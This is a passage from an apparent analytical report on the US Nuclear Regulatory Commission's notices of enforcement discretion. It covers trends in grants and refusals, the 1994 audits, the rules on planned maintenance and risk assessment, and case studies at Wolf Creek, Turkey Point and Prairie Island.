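The early list also covers more than operating reactors with equipment out of service. Eleven of its entries are for Rancho Seco, Shoreham and Fort St Vrain, which had stopped operating by the end of 1989. In one of these, the NRC let Shoreham depart from a requirement for quarterly drills, and another concerned Shoreham's training simulator. Some entries for operating plants concern other matters, such as staff qualifications at Hope Creek and the security plan at St Lucie.

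Separate entries can also concern the same problem. On 15 March 1994 the NRC sent letters to Braidwood, Byron and Diablo Canyon, all about the pressure at which the safety valves on the main steam pipes open. The web list gives Byron's two reactors and one at Braidwood three consecutive numbers in October 2001, but covers all three reactors at Browns Ferry with one number in 2017. The 11 grants in 2014 include an extension of a NOED that Turkey Point already had. None of these inconsistencies in counting is large enough to explain a fall from 73 a year to three.

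### Equipment and plants that recur

Diesel generators, the standard example of equipment under a time limit, appear in 27 of the titles in Zimmerman's list. At least a dozen more titles concern other parts of the emergency power supply. About 40 concern containment, covering airlocks, isolation valves, sprays and pressure instruments. More than 50 mention tests or surveillance, so much of the early discretion concerned checks that a plant had missed or could not sensibly perform at the time, rather than broken equipment.

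The web list does not name equipment, so this exercise cannot be repeated for later years from the list alone. Of its 71 entries since 2004, 23 are from July or August, about twice the share that an even spread would give. All six decisions in 2012 came between 12 July and 23 August. Hot weather may explain this, because it warms the water that plants use for cooling and strains the grid, but checking would mean reading the individual letters.

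In the early 1990s the single reactor then called WNP 2, in Washington State, had 12 NOEDs, and the three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut had 13 between them. Wolf Creek, a one-reactor plant in Kansas, had only three. It now appears on the web list more often than any other plant, with eight grants and one refusal between 2007 and 2024. Those nine entries are about 15% of all entries since 2007, although Wolf Creek is only one of roughly a hundred reactors. Palisades, Catawba and D.C. Cook follow with six each, although Catawba and Cook each have two reactors.

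Repeated NOEDs at one plant could result from poor maintenance, unusually tight time limits or managers who are quick to request them. The NRC asks each licensee what it did about any earlier occurrence of the same problem, so the letters should show whether Wolf Creek repeatedly requested discretion for the same fault.

### Two refusals

The web list records 130 grants (including the extension) and two refusals, a refusal rate of 1.5%. The NRC refused a request from the Farley plant in Alabama in July 2012 and one from Wolf Creek in October 2013. It had granted two other Wolf Creek requests earlier in 2013.

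Both refusals came within a 15-month period, among the 11 decisions listed for 2012 and 2013. The lists show no refusals in the twelve years before that or among the 36 entries since. The NRC may have been stricter for a while, or it may have listed refusals only during that period, as the page's title refers to NOEDs "issued".

Gaps in the numbering may point to unlisted refusals, because the NRC numbered the two known refusals in the same series as the grants. Five numbers are missing from the regional series, two from 2002 and one each from 2003, 2011 and 2012. They could be refusals, withdrawn requests or clerical errors (the NRC also used at least two numbers twice). Even if all five were refusals, the refusal rate would be only about 5%.

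A separate count of requests comes from the periodic approval that federal agencies need for the paperwork they ask of the public. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Operating Power Reactors* gives an average of four requests a year over three approval cycles. The approval record, the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Power Reactors* (2017), shows that the agency cut its forecast because of these figures. Cycles normally last three years, so the average probably covers 2008 to 2016. The web list has 39 entries for those years, or 4.3 a year. The two averages are close, which suggests that few formal requests are missing from the list.

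The low refusal rate does not show that the NRC grants nearly everything licensees want. When NRC staff discourage a weak request on an informal call, the licensee has little reason to pursue it, and the case is then counted as neither a grant nor a refusal. We would expect a low refusal rate from a strict regulator whose criteria are well understood as well as from a lenient one. In 1995 the NRC told its staff to keep notes on abandoned requests, which could have helped distinguish between these explanations if the NRC had continued the notes and published them.

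### Why the number fell

The number of NOEDs granted dropped twice. In the first half of 1994 the NRC was still granting them at a rate of about 75 a year, so the fall to 17 in 2000 began after that. The annual number then stayed between 12 and 20 until 2003, and dropped to two in 2004.

Plant closures explain very little of the fall in NOEDs, which was more than 95%. About 110 reactors were operating in 1990, and the NRC more recently counted 94 (63 pressurised-water and 31 boiling-water), a decline of about 15%.

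Stricter guidance more likely explains the first drop. The November 1995 rewrite of the guidance left the policy itself unchanged, as the NRC's *Issue 180 Notice Enforcement Discretion* records, but gave staff more precise instructions on when to apply it. Region III, in the Midwest, had granted 20 NOEDs in the 15 months to June 1994. Its January 2000 letter to Point Beach is numbered 99-3-001, which suggests that the region had granted no others in the 1999 series.

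This explanation does not fit the second drop, which happened before the next complete rewrite was issued. That rewrite, announced in the NRC's *Change Notice 05-005* (2005), came out in February 2005, after a year in which the NRC had granted discretion only twice. Staff may, however, have begun to apply a stricter approach while they were drafting the new text.

Better technical specifications probably also contributed to the first drop. After the 1995 rule, licensees no longer needed a NOED for requirements they had moved out of their licences. Zimmerman's list has 11 entries, under 4% of the total, for fire protection, pipe restraints, chlorine detectors and turbine overspeed protection, which are requirements of a kind plants could often move. The many entries about testing may be more important, since today's template lets a licensee postpone a missed test by up to its full interval,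 which removes some of the need for NOEDs. But even without every NOED that has tests or surveillance in its title, more than 250 of the 313 would remain.

The effect of longer completion times is harder to judge. The NRC had approved several by 1995, and each gave a plant more time before it had to request discretion. Calculated completion times could not have caused either drop, because no plant used them until 2007. They may be keeping the number of NOEDs low now, but the web list doesn't clearly show this. The NRC granted eight NOEDs from 2015 to 2019 and 16 from 2020 to 2025, and numbers this small can double by chance.

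Better maintenance should also reduce the demand for extra time. Its effect would normally be gradual, which fits the 1990s better than the fall from 20 to two in a single year. The lists don't show how often equipment broke down or how long repairs took, which we would need to know to test this explanation.

The cost of applying probably did not deter licensees. The NRC allows 150 hours for a request, which comes to about $40,000 at its rate of $265 an hour. That is far less than the $300,000 its analysts once estimated for a single day's shutdown.

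### Whether the leeway moved into amendments

The remaining possible explanation for the fall is that the NRC may have become quicker at issuing emergency and exigent amendments. If so, it could be granting as much extra time as before, but through amendments instead of enforcement discretion.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined all 29 NOEDs that headquarters granted over 15 months in the early 1990s and found that 18 led to a licence amendment between one week and about a month later. These 18 NOEDs covered the wait for the amendment. If the NRC had issued the amendments faster, the NOEDs would have been unnecessary and the plants would still have had their extra time. Some of the amendments may also have removed the underlying problem, so that the licensee never had to ask for discretion again.

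The split between headquarters and the regions gives some indirect evidence that quicker amendments were not the main cause of the decline. Headquarters handled most of the problems that needed an amendment, so if quicker amendments had been the main cause, its count should have fallen further than the regions'. Instead, it fell from 45 in 1990 to 12 in 2000, while the regional count fell from 44 to five. By 2003 headquarters' count had fallen to four and the regions' had risen to 16. Quicker amendments may have replaced some headquarters NOEDs, but they do not readily explain the larger fall in the regions during the 1990s, or the regions' drop from 16 in 2003 to one in 2004.

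A yearly count of emergency and exigent amendments would be a much better test, but the NRC does not appear to publish one. It must announce every amendment it issues, so a count could be compiled from three decades of its monthly notices, such as the one for 27 February to 26 March (NRC, 2026). For these amendments to offset the whole fall since the early 1990s, the NRC would have to be issuing about 70 more of them a year than it did then. That is more than one extra a week, which seems unlikely, but a smaller shift could easily have gone unnoticed.

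The figures so far indicate that the NRC uses this form of discretion far less than it did. They do not show that plants get less extra time overall, because neither list records the time licensees gain from enforcement guidance memoranda, longer completion times and postponed tests.

### The missing denominator

Neither list includes plants that finish a repair on the last permitted day or plants that run out of time and shut down. The lists therefore cannot show what share of repairs overrun, or how often a licensee at risk of overrunning asks for discretion instead of complying.

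The share of completion-time uses that end in discretion depends heavily on how often reactors use them, which the lists do not show. If each of 94 reactors used an ordinary completion time ten times a year, two NOEDs a year would mean that about one use in 470 ended in discretion. At a hundred uses per reactor, it would be one in 4,700. Plant logs should record when operators declare equipment inoperable and when they return it to service, but the NRC does not use those logs to compile its lists.

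The number of NOEDs is also a poor measure of the amount of extra time, because one may cover a few hours and another several months. In 1994 the NRC's database could not reliably show how much time licensees had used, because it mostly held expected closing dates. If a licensee received seven days and used three, the database usually showed seven. The web list doesn't give durations.

The NRC's forecasts can't replace a current count. The NRC's *Information Collection* (2026), a notice published in May, proposed to renew the agency's approval for the paperwork. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* (2026), the agency still expects four requests a year, the figure it adopted in 2017. From then until the end of 2025, the list averages just over two a year.

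## What audits, inspections and field studies found

In 1994, a team of NRC staff and the agency's Inspector General, who audits the NRC independently of its management, each reviewed the NOED files to see how well the NRC had made its decisions.

### The two reviews of 1994

The reviews followed outside criticism of notices of enforcement discretion (NOEDs). Paul Blanch, Stephen Comley and Ernest Hadley had raised concerns about them on behalf of a public interest group called We The People. Senator Joseph Lieberman questioned whether the Atomic Energy Act gave the NRC the authority to grant them. The NRC treats a NOED as a statement of how it intends to respond to a breach. It can still penalise the breach if the licensee's facts turn out to be wrong or the licensee does not keep to the NOED's terms. In May 1994, while preparing answers for Congress and the press, NRC staff noticed that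 they had not been applying the policy consistently.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined all 49 NOEDs that headquarters and Region III had granted since the policy took effect in March 1993. The auditors checked documents and deadlines but left the NRC team to judge whether the technical decisions were right and whether licensees were abusing the process. Team members could not review their own decisions, but they did review their colleagues', and the conclusion that the decisions were technically sound depends on their judgment alone.

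Both groups found that staff generally followed the procedures. In 42 of the 49 cases, the licensee's written request usually arrived within 24 hours of the oral one. The NRC's reply was late in 11 cases, mostly by a few days. Staff could ask a licensee for more information, but the auditors found no record of their doing so in any of the 49 cases. They may have asked by telephone, in which case the files do not show how persistently they questioned the licensee.

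The most serious inconsistency was that, on two occasions, NRC staff appeared not to enforce the licence after the permitted time had run out, because they were still deciding whether to grant the plant's request for discretion.

Staff had also been too lenient with plants that were starting up. The policy set stricter criteria for startups because a reactor that is already shut down does not need discretion to avoid a shutdown. One such criterion was showing that the broken equipment had no safety function in the mode the plant was about to enter. The auditors did not find these criteria reflected in the documents for any of the five startup cases in their sample. The NRC team concluded that the decisions had not reduced safety, but that staff had treated most startup requests like requests from plants at power.

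Some NOEDs from headquarters lasted far longer than a typical repair, and the manual set no limit on the wait for a licence amendment. One lasted three months, and another lasted five months without leading to an amendment. In two other cases, the NRC had worked on the amendment for more than a month and had not finished when the licensee shut the plant down.

The NRC penalises underlying violations partly so that licensees do not come to rely on discretion, but it followed up inconsistently. Inspectors had looked into the cause in 14 of the 20 Region III cases. Three more were too recent for follow-up, and in the other three the auditors found no record of a follow-up and no plan for one. They found little evidence of follow-up in the headquarters cases. Headquarters managers thought the regions were responsible for it, while regional managers disagreed among themselves about who was.

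The NRC team was more positive. It found that staff had taken proper enforcement action in most cases that warranted it, with three apparent minor violations left undocumented. But no one can judge whether a case warranted action without investigating why the plant needed extra time.

### What the NRC changed

On 16 September 1994, without waiting for a full rewrite of the guidance, William Russell, who headed the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, told managers that staff must not let a licensee ignore an expired limit while they considered its request. Staff were to apply the startup criteria as written, which he expected to reduce startup NOEDs substantially. A deputy executive director would have to approve any NOED related to severe weather, because staff had been granting some of these for reasons of public welfare that the policy did not cover.

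The staff reported their conclusions to the Commission in SECY-95-078 in March 1995. In November they rewrote the guidance but left the policy unchanged. According to the NRC's *Issue 180*, the matter entered the agency's generic safety issues programme only in February 1996, after the staff had dealt with it. The NRC classed it as a clarification of existing requirements and closed it.

The new guidance made each region responsible for following up every NOED at its plants, including those issued by headquarters. Staff had to check the licensee's claims and compensatory measures before granting the NOED if possible, or soon afterwards if not. The NRC also told staff to record which of the licensee's arguments they had accepted, because a letter saying only that they had reviewed the arguments gave the impression that they had accepted the bad ones too.

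Staff were to look closely at requests that resulted from poor planning, such as when the licensee lacked a repair part. In the earlier example of the cracked generator part, the licensee would therefore have had to explain why it had no spare.

Later audits examined NRC enforcement more broadly. In *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* (1997), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC for letting some licensees leave known safety problems uncorrected for too long. The NRC Office of the Inspector General published its *Audit of NRC's Enforcement Program* in 2008, and NRC officials generally agreed with the findings. No later public audit appears to have repeated the 1994 review of individual NOEDs.

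### From repairs to planned maintenance

While the reviewers were studying what happened when completion times ran out, licensees had been changing how they used those times. The limits were meant for equipment that broke unexpectedly, but a limiting condition for operation applies whenever the equipment is out of service, whatever the reason. A licensee can take apart a working generator and have the same 72 hours to restore it as if it had failed.

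In October 1990, NRC commissioner Curtiss asked the agency's staff what they thought of licensees choosing to take equipment out of service for work while the reactor was running (*Voluntary Entry to Technical Specification Limiting Conditions for Operation (LCOs)*, Curtiss 1990). Curtiss had found on plant visits that some licensees did this routinely, for example on a quarterly schedule. Others did such work only when the reactor was shut down or the equipment had already failed.

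The clearest contrast was between two plants with the same owner, Northern States Power. Prairie Island did a lot of maintenance at power and had completed its latest refuelling outage in 25 days, including tests of all its steam generator tubes. Monticello did not take equipment out of service at power just for preventive maintenance, and its refuelling outages typically lasted about twice as long. NRC staff considered both plants good performers. Reactor type may explain some of the difference in outage length, since Prairie Island has pressurised-water reactors and Monticello has a boiling-water reactor.

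The industry also had safety arguments for the practice. Vermont Yankee, whose guideline Curtiss attached, expected planned work to make equipment more reliable and reduce breakdowns. Doing several jobs on a system at once would mean taking it out of service less often and would leave control room staff with fewer distractions during busy periods. Before starting, staff had to have parts, permits and people ready and complete any required tests of the alternative safety systems, none of which they could do before a sudden breakdown.

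The guideline required a senior review and the plant manager's approval if the work would use more than 60% of the permitted time, or about 43 hours of a 72-hour limit. The same review applied if planned maintenance would raise a system's total unavailability over the previous 12 months above 5%.

When choosing the day to start, planners also had to allow for the time needed to get an emergency licence change or a "waiver of compliance" (an earlier name for the kind of relief that NOEDs provide) in case the work overran. This was sensible contingency planning, but it also meant that licensees were thinking about how to get an exception before they began work they had chosen to do. The NRC's current rule against using NOEDs for planned maintenance addresses this problem.

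The NRC was slow to settle on a common position. Its staff told Curtiss in November 1990 that licensees should evaluate whether the work would bring a net safety benefit, and promised draft guidelines by the end of the year. In *Voluntary Entry Into Action Statements for the Purpose of Performing Preventive Maintenance*, Curtiss (1991) reported in February that some licensees had still not done this evaluation. NRC views also seemed to differ between regions, and even between resident inspectors. The NRC sent its regional administrators a one-page guidance memo on 30 April.

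In July 1991 the NRC issued its maintenance rule, section 50.65, under which licensees "should" take account of all the equipment out of service before doing preventive maintenance. By mid-1994, senior NRC managers visiting plants had become concerned that licensees were doing more maintenance at power without adequately evaluating its effect on safety. Some licensees limited planned work to one train of one system, while others took equipment out of several systems at once, as long as they stayed within their technical specifications.

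The individual limits gave little protection against taking several pieces of equipment out of service at once. Each limit assumed a single random failure in a system and allowed a reasonable time to repair it. A licensee that took a generator and several pumps on the same train out of service together might meet the time limit for each item, although nobody had considered the combination when setting those limits. In October 1994 the NRC's executive director, James Taylor, warned the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that promotes good practice, that such combinations could be "detrimental to plant safety" even though the technical specifications did not prohibit them.

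### The duty to assess risk first

The strongest figures on how licensees assessed the effect of equipment being out of service come from inspections under the maintenance rule. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power* (1998) gives results for the first 50 inspections with published reports. Every licensee had a programme for these assessments, but at five sites inspectors found that the licensee had put the plant into at least one condition without assessing it. They found weaknesses at another 19 sites, including assessment tools that left out some of the equipment most important to safety.

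Almost half the sites therefore had a problem, though some problems were more serious than others. An item missing from an assessment tool may never affect a decision. The NRC did not always calculate the risk at the five sites with missed assessments, but it believed that some of the plants had been at substantially greater risk than their licensees realised.

The 1991 rule only recommended the assessments, so the NRC could not require them and a licensee could drop them altogether. In *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule*, Callan (1997), then the NRC's executive director, recommended making them mandatory. The Commission told the staff to go ahead that December.

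The revision to 10 CFR 50.65 proposed in 1998 would have required licensees to use the assessment to keep the plant out of "risk-significant configurations". Nearly all commenters were concerned about the wording. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that such terms were new and subjective, and that the assessment might forbid something the technical specifications allowed. Travers (1999), in *Final Revision to 10 CFR 50.65 to Require Licensees to Perform Assessments*, acknowledged that the proposed text could be read as banning any such configuration, however small its risk or short its duration.

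The final rule, section 50.65(a)(4), instead requires a licensee to "assess and manage the increase in risk" before maintenance. The rule covers repairs, tests and preventive work, whether the reactor is at power or shut down. A licensee may limit the assessment to equipment found significant in a risk-informed evaluation.

The rule was stronger than the old recommendation, but it limited plants less than the 1998 proposal would have because it does not set a maximum level of risk. Travers explained that a licensee that failed to assess a condition would normally receive only a non-cited violation if the condition turned out not to be risky. The NRC published the rule in July 1999, and it took effect in November 2000, about ten years after Curtiss had asked about the practice.

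According to Travers, the limiting conditions had been developed partly for random failures, but licensees had used them to justify deliberately removing equipment from service. The staff still accepted a technical specification as the assessment when a licensee took one item out of service and everything else was working, but objected to relying on it when several items were out at the same time.

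### How staff work against the time limits

*Implementation of Risk Monitor at a U.S. Nuclear Power Plant* (Moreno, Tirsun and Trull, 2019) describes how one plant with two reactors now applies the rule. Scheduling begins eight weeks before the work. Four weeks before the work, a coordinator enters the planned jobs into risk software, which gives each combination a colour from green for very low risk to red for high risk. Staff may not schedule work that would put the plant in the red category. In the final week, a risk analyst checks the schedule for subtle effects the coordinator may have missed. The director of work management then challenges the schedule before approving it.

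In one example, planners had scheduled maintenance on an auxiliary feedwater pump and a cooling water pump at the same time, which the software rated yellow. The jobs didn't need to overlap, so they did them one after the other, and each was rated green. This lowers the peak risk, but the total risk may fall by less than the colours suggest, because each pump is still out for the same number of hours and the plant avoids only the extra risk of having both out at once.

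The software also depends on people to account for what it leaves out. Its model covers faults inside the plant and treats fire qualitatively, but it does not include floods or high winds. The two reactors have separate models, so staff must enter an outage of a shared system in both. Moreno and colleagues, who work for Westinghouse, a seller of nuclear services, describe how the process is meant to work but do not report how often it catches a mistake or how often staff override it.

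For *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993), the political scientist Paul Schulman studied how people behaved at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Schulman argued that the plant was reliable because its departments constantly negotiated over how to handle changes in their work, rather than because everyone followed a fixed routine. In this view, disagreement between departments can be useful because one may notice a danger that another has missed. The meetings at Moreno's plant give staff a formal chance to disagree.

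In *Organizing Maintenance Work at Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (1996), the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier compared maintenance at Diablo Canyon and at North Anna, in Virginia. Crews at Diablo Canyon followed written procedures closely, and engineers were available to revise a procedure quickly if it did not fit the job. That support is especially valuable under a time limit, when a crew that has to wait two days for a corrected procedure may be tempted to improvise.

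For *Shouldering Risks* (2005), the anthropologist Constance Perin reconstructed events at three US plants and found that staff repeatedly had to weigh keeping the plant running against reducing risk. Perin thought the industry relied too heavily on calculation and control and undervalued what experienced people could infer from the situation at hand. A colour-coded schedule could make this problem worse if staff treated green as proof that a job was safe. It could also help by giving a coordinator an agreed reason to delay a job that the production side wants done.

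These studies explain how staff can stay cautious under time pressure, but they cover only a few plants and do not measure how often a deadline leads staff to rush a repair or declare doubtful equipment operable.

### Whether the exceptions became routine

There is strong evidence that completion times, which were meant to allow for unexpected failures, became a regular tool for scheduling maintenance. This happened under the existing text, without the NRC deciding that it should. The practice was saving licensees time in refuelling outages by 1990, and the NRC expected electricity deregulation to increase the pressure for shorter outages.

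The evidence for NOEDs is more mixed. The NRC described them as infrequent, but by 1994 it was granting them far more often than that, and some staff were letting deadlines pass before deciding on requests. The agency corrected these practices after outside criticism and now grants only a few NOEDs a year.

Defenders of planned maintenance at power would reply that routine use of the time limits does not by itself erode safety. A generator that mechanics service on a planned day, with parts ready and the other generator recently tested, may be safer over the year than one left alone until it breaks. Postponing the work to a refuelling outage also carries risk, because a shut-down reactor still needs power. A licensee that assesses the risk and keeps it low is using the time limit more carefully than the licence literally requires.

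This is a good argument, but it depends on the assessment being done well and the total time out of service staying small. Vermont Yankee's 5% threshold for senior review is about 18 days a year. At the example plant used earlier, 18 days without generator A would add about 4.5 in a million to a normal yearly core damage frequency of 10 in a million. Better maintenance would have to reduce risk elsewhere by about that much to offset the increase, even though each outage might be well within its time limit.

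The 1998 inspection results show that licensees often fell short on the assessments while these were voluntary. The NRC did not compare the added risk of planned maintenance with the benefit of more reliable equipment, so the results do not show whether the maintenance had made plants less safe overall. The time limits seem to have lost much of their original purpose in the 1990s. The 1999 rule seems to have restored some control by a different method, though how much depends on whether anyone checks the assessments.

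### Fewer inspection hours

In February 2026 NRC staff proposed large cuts to the baseline inspection programme, which covers every operating plant. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports that direct inspection of a typical reactor would fall from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, a 38% reduction that includes some changes the NRC had approved in 2025. The staff would drop some inspection procedures, move their most important parts into others, and examine fewer samples under many of the remaining procedures. The NRC has since revised the programme.

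The staff argue that inspectors should concentrate on what matters most for risk. The effect on time limits therefore depends on which hours are cut. At a one-reactor site, the 87 to 113 hours planned for reviewing operability judgements would be about 7% to 9% of the new total. Alongside the cuts, the NRC has added a requirement to check whether licensees keep their risk models up to date.

Inspectors also learn about equipment in the course of other work. A resident inspector watching a pump test might notice a vibration that the licensee never recorded because it saw no problem. Inspectors who spend fewer hours in the plant probably have fewer chances to notice such things. In 1994 the NRC relied on resident inspectors to find out why licensees had needed NOEDs, and even then the follow-up was incomplete.

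The staff also proposed making the test for whether an inspection finding is "more than minor" less subjective and more closely tied to safety. If more violations count as minor under the new test, staff could decide without Office of Enforcement approval to take no action in more NOED cases, even if inspectors follow up every NOED.

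## Individual cases, from request to outcome

Letters from 2013 partly explain why the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas has asked for so many Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) since 2007. Two of its requests in 2013 concerned the same air-conditioning unit. The NRC granted the first and refused the second.

### Wolf Creek, 2013: one air conditioner, a grant and a refusal

The air conditioner is one of two that cool the rooms holding the plant's batteries, switchgear and inverters, which turn battery power into alternating current for safety instruments. Each unit serves one train. Under the plant's manual, staff once had seven days to repair a unit before they had to declare the electrical equipment inoperable. In May 2012 NRC inspectors raised concerns about a calculation meant to show that either unit could cool both trains, partly because it relied on temporary fans without a safety-grade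 power supply. By 2013 the seven-day allowance no longer applied.

Broschak (2013), writing for the licensee, explained in *Submittal of Information Related to the Request for Notice of Enforcement Discretion* that when an air conditioner failed, both inverters on its train became inoperable. The technical specifications gave 24 hours to repair one inverter but had no entry for two on the same train. The plant therefore came under LCO 3.0.3, the default rule, and had to begin shutting down within an hour. Because a licensee may not enter LCO 3.0.3 deliberately, staff also could not take an air conditioner out of service for preventive maintenance while the reactor was running.

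On 17 June 2013 an oil sample from unit A contained too much aluminium, and the manufacturer agreed that the unit was no longer reliable. The reactor was at full power when staff declared the unit out of service at 11:11. They asked for more time, and the NRC granted 168 hours at 16:07. Mechanics replaced the compressor and finished testing it at 22:20 on 21 June, having used about four and a half of the seven days, according to Wolf Creek Generating Station's *Licensee Event Report*. The reactor stayed at power, as the NRC intends when it grants a NOED for one failed component with a predictable repair time.

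On 11 September operators noticed low oil and extra vibration, much as in June. This time the licensee shut the reactor down. The NRC's *Technical Specification Required Shutdown Due to Loss of Cooling to Switchgear Rooms* (2013) reports that the reactor was at half power by that evening. During the shutdown, mechanics replaced the switch that senses the unit's oil pressure.

Five weeks later, at 10:50 on 18 October, the unit stopped with a low oil pressure warning. Mechanics restarted it at 11:00, but it stopped again at 11:41. The gauges showed normal pressure, and after three test runs that afternoon the mechanics traced the fault to the pressure switch, apparently the one they had fitted in September. The repair would take about 24 hours. Operators had the reactor in hot standby (Mode 3) by 17:35, an hour before the deadline, and had until 00:41 the next day to reach hot shutdown (Mode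 4).

On a call at 20:00, the licensee asked to stay in hot standby for up to 72 hours, counted from 11:41. It had installed a temporary air conditioner, with a spare, and posted a fire watch because the temporary equipment breached fire barriers. It calculated that, even without credit for these precautions, the 72 hours would add about 5 in 100 million to the chance of core damage, a tenth of the NOED threshold. It also argued that cooling the plant further could raise the risk. Its shutdown risk model, which it built in 1999 but never fully approved, showed notably higher risk in hot shutdown, where the plant no longer injects emergency water automatically and depends more on its operators.

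The NRC's analysts also left out the precautions, but their figure was above the threshold, so it was more than nine times the licensee's. The NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation* (2013) explains why the two sides could not settle the difference on the call. The licensee had recently updated its risk model, and the NRC's staff could not tell in the time available whether the changes were appropriate. The temporary air conditioner would also stop if the grid failed, and the licensee did not know how fast the rooms would then heat up or how long the equipment would last. The NRC refused the request at 23:10, about an hour and a half before the hot shutdown deadline, so the plant had to keep cooling down on the original timetable.

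The refusal followed the rule that the licensee must prove its case. But the NRC compared the added risk with a fixed threshold rather than with the risk of cooling down, the comparison that usually justifies a NOED. Its letter does not discuss the 1999 model. The October estimate also raises a question about June, because at the same rate 168 hours would have added more than twice the threshold. But the plant's condition was different in October, when a service water pump was away for refurbishment, and the NRC may have given the precautions more credit in June.

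The licensee planned to install redundant air conditioners in the autumn of 2016. Until then, the gap in the technical specifications would remain a problem whenever an air conditioner failed.

### Turkey Point, 2014: cooling water above the limit

Turkey Point, a two-reactor plant in southern Florida, needed enforcement discretion in July 2014 because the water in its cooling canals was too warm, although nothing had broken. The canals are the plant's ultimate heat sink, the body of water that absorbs its waste heat, and the licence limited the average temperature of the water they supplied to 100°F (38°C). Florida Power & Light, the licensee, blamed low rainfall and algae, which were absorbing sunlight. The algae had reached 1.8 million cells per millilitre, compared with the usual 50,000. The company was treating the water gradually because killing all the algae at once would have damaged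 the canals' ecosystem unacceptably.

The licence allowed no time for repairs in this condition. When the water passed 100°F at 14:54 on 20 July, both reactors had 12 hours to reach hot standby and 36 to reach cold shutdown. The licensee had already applied on 10 July to raise the limit permanently to 104°F, after temperatures approached the existing limit in June. A week after applying, it asked the NRC to treat the application as an emergency.

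The licensee argued that southern Florida needed both reactors to keep the grid's voltage stable while demand was high. The NRC checked this with information from the Florida Reliability Coordinating Council, an independent grid body. The licensee had also calculated that its heat exchangers could remove more heat than the safety analysis required at any temperature up to 104°F. In its *Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED) for Florida Power and Light Company* (2014), the NRC accepted that the added chance of a large early release was below its threshold, which matched its own analysts' result. The notice gave no figure for this added chance and did not mention the chance of core damage.

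The NRC granted the request at 18:00, about three hours after the water passed the limit, under the route for natural events. The licensee promised hourly temperature checks, more frequent cleaning of the heat exchangers, and performance tests at least twice a week instead of monthly. The NOED would end as soon as any one of these happened:

- ten days passed
- the water exceeded 103°F
- its peak temperature stayed below 96°F for three days in a row and was falling
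- the NRC approved the higher limit
- the grid could lose both reactors without reaching the highest level of emergency alert.

The last condition is unusually well designed because it ends the permission when the reason for it disappears, even if the ten days have not passed.

On 29 July the water was still fluctuating around or above 100°F, and the licensee asked for ten more days while the NRC finished reviewing the new limit, and for a change to the 103°F condition. The NRC agreed to both in its *Extension of Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED) for Florida Power and Light* (2014). Water above 103°F would now start a new time limit instead of ending the NOED. The limit allowed 12 hours to reach hot standby and another 30 to reach cold shutdown, and it applied only while the water stayed above 103°F. The temperature could therefore peak for a few hours without either reactor having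 to shut down. The NRC had relaxed this safeguard within ten days of setting it, although the analysis still supported operation up to 104°F.

The NRC then raised the limit permanently to 104°F. A notice in the Federal Register (2014) on 30 July had invited comments on the change until 13 August, and the notice of its approval appeared there on 14 August. Notices take some days to publish, so the NRC had probably decided before the comment period ended.

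The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Turkey Point Nuclear Plant in Hot Water* accepted the engineering case that warmer water might require workers to clean the heat exchangers' tubes more often but did not reduce the plant's safety margins. The group objected to the expedited review because it cut short the public's chance to comment. The objection is fair because the licensee knew in June that the water was close to the limit. Applying then would have left more time for comments, though perhaps not the full 30 days.

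### Prairie Island, 2001: a missing explanation

At Prairie Island in Minnesota, some of the licensee's staff already knew of a possible cause of the failure when the NRC granted extra time, but the NRC had not heard about it.

On 9 April 2001 operators took D6, one of Unit 2's two diesel generators, out of service for a 24-hour test, which started a seven-day time limit. They stopped the test after four hours because pressure was rising in the engine's crankcase. An inspection the next day found scuffing in one cylinder, and mechanics began replacing its piston and lining. On 13 April the licensee, Nuclear Management Company, asked for three more days in case the work overran.

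The licensee estimated the added chance of core damage at about 1 in 10 million, a fifth of the NRC's guideline. It also argued that a shut-down reactor would still need emergency power to remove decay heat. It assumed that any failure of D5, the other generator, would be independent of the fault in D6. NRC analysts reached a similar result, according to the NRC's *Prairie Island Nuclear Generating Plant* (2001). The agency granted the request on a call that began at about 07:30 on 16 April, two hours before the limit expired.

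Resident inspectors had confirmed most of the licensee's precautions before the decision. They later found that staff had not put up some of the promised signs restricting access to equipment, and staff corrected this at once. D6 returned to service on 17 April after 206 hours, so the plant used 38 of its 72 extra hours.

The cause was the lubricating oil. In 1996 the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had problems with almost identical engines, which were burning low-sulphur fuel with a lubricating oil made for high-sulphur fuel. This combination leaves carbon behind the piston rings, and the rings then scrape the cylinders. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the NRC both warned other plants that year.

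A special inspection by the NRC (2001) examined how Prairie Island handled the warnings. Staff decided in 1996 that their stored fuel still contained enough sulphur, but the plant kept topping up its tanks with low-sulphur fuel. The sulphur content fell from about 0.18% to less than 0.10% in 1999, below the level of roughly 0.12% given in the warnings. Staff repeatedly postponed a full review and closed it in July 2000 without changing the oil. They recorded the crankcase pressure every month, but nobody noticed that it had been rising for about two years as the sulphur fell.

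On 16 April, the day the NRC granted the NOED, the engine's manufacturer told plant staff that the oil was a probable cause, but the staff discounted this. An engineer who knew about Calvert Cliffs had taken part in one of the calls with the NRC but had not pointed out the similarity to colleagues or managers. On 8 May the licensee's investigators concluded that the oil was the cause, but they could not decide whether the generators still counted as operable. A manager gave them 24 hours to decide. The next day the licensee declared both generators inoperable and shut Unit 2 down, three weeks after D6 had returned to service.

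The NRC gave two different accounts of why it had not received complete information. Its *Predecisional Enforcement Conference* (2002) summarises an investigation which concluded that two employees had deliberately failed to provide it. One of them, an engineering supervisor, had also withheld a document from inspectors in May. The final penalty notice, *EA-02-068* (2002), attributes the omission to staff wrongly judging the information irrelevant or inaccurate. The NRC added that with complete information it might have required more precautions or refused the NOED.

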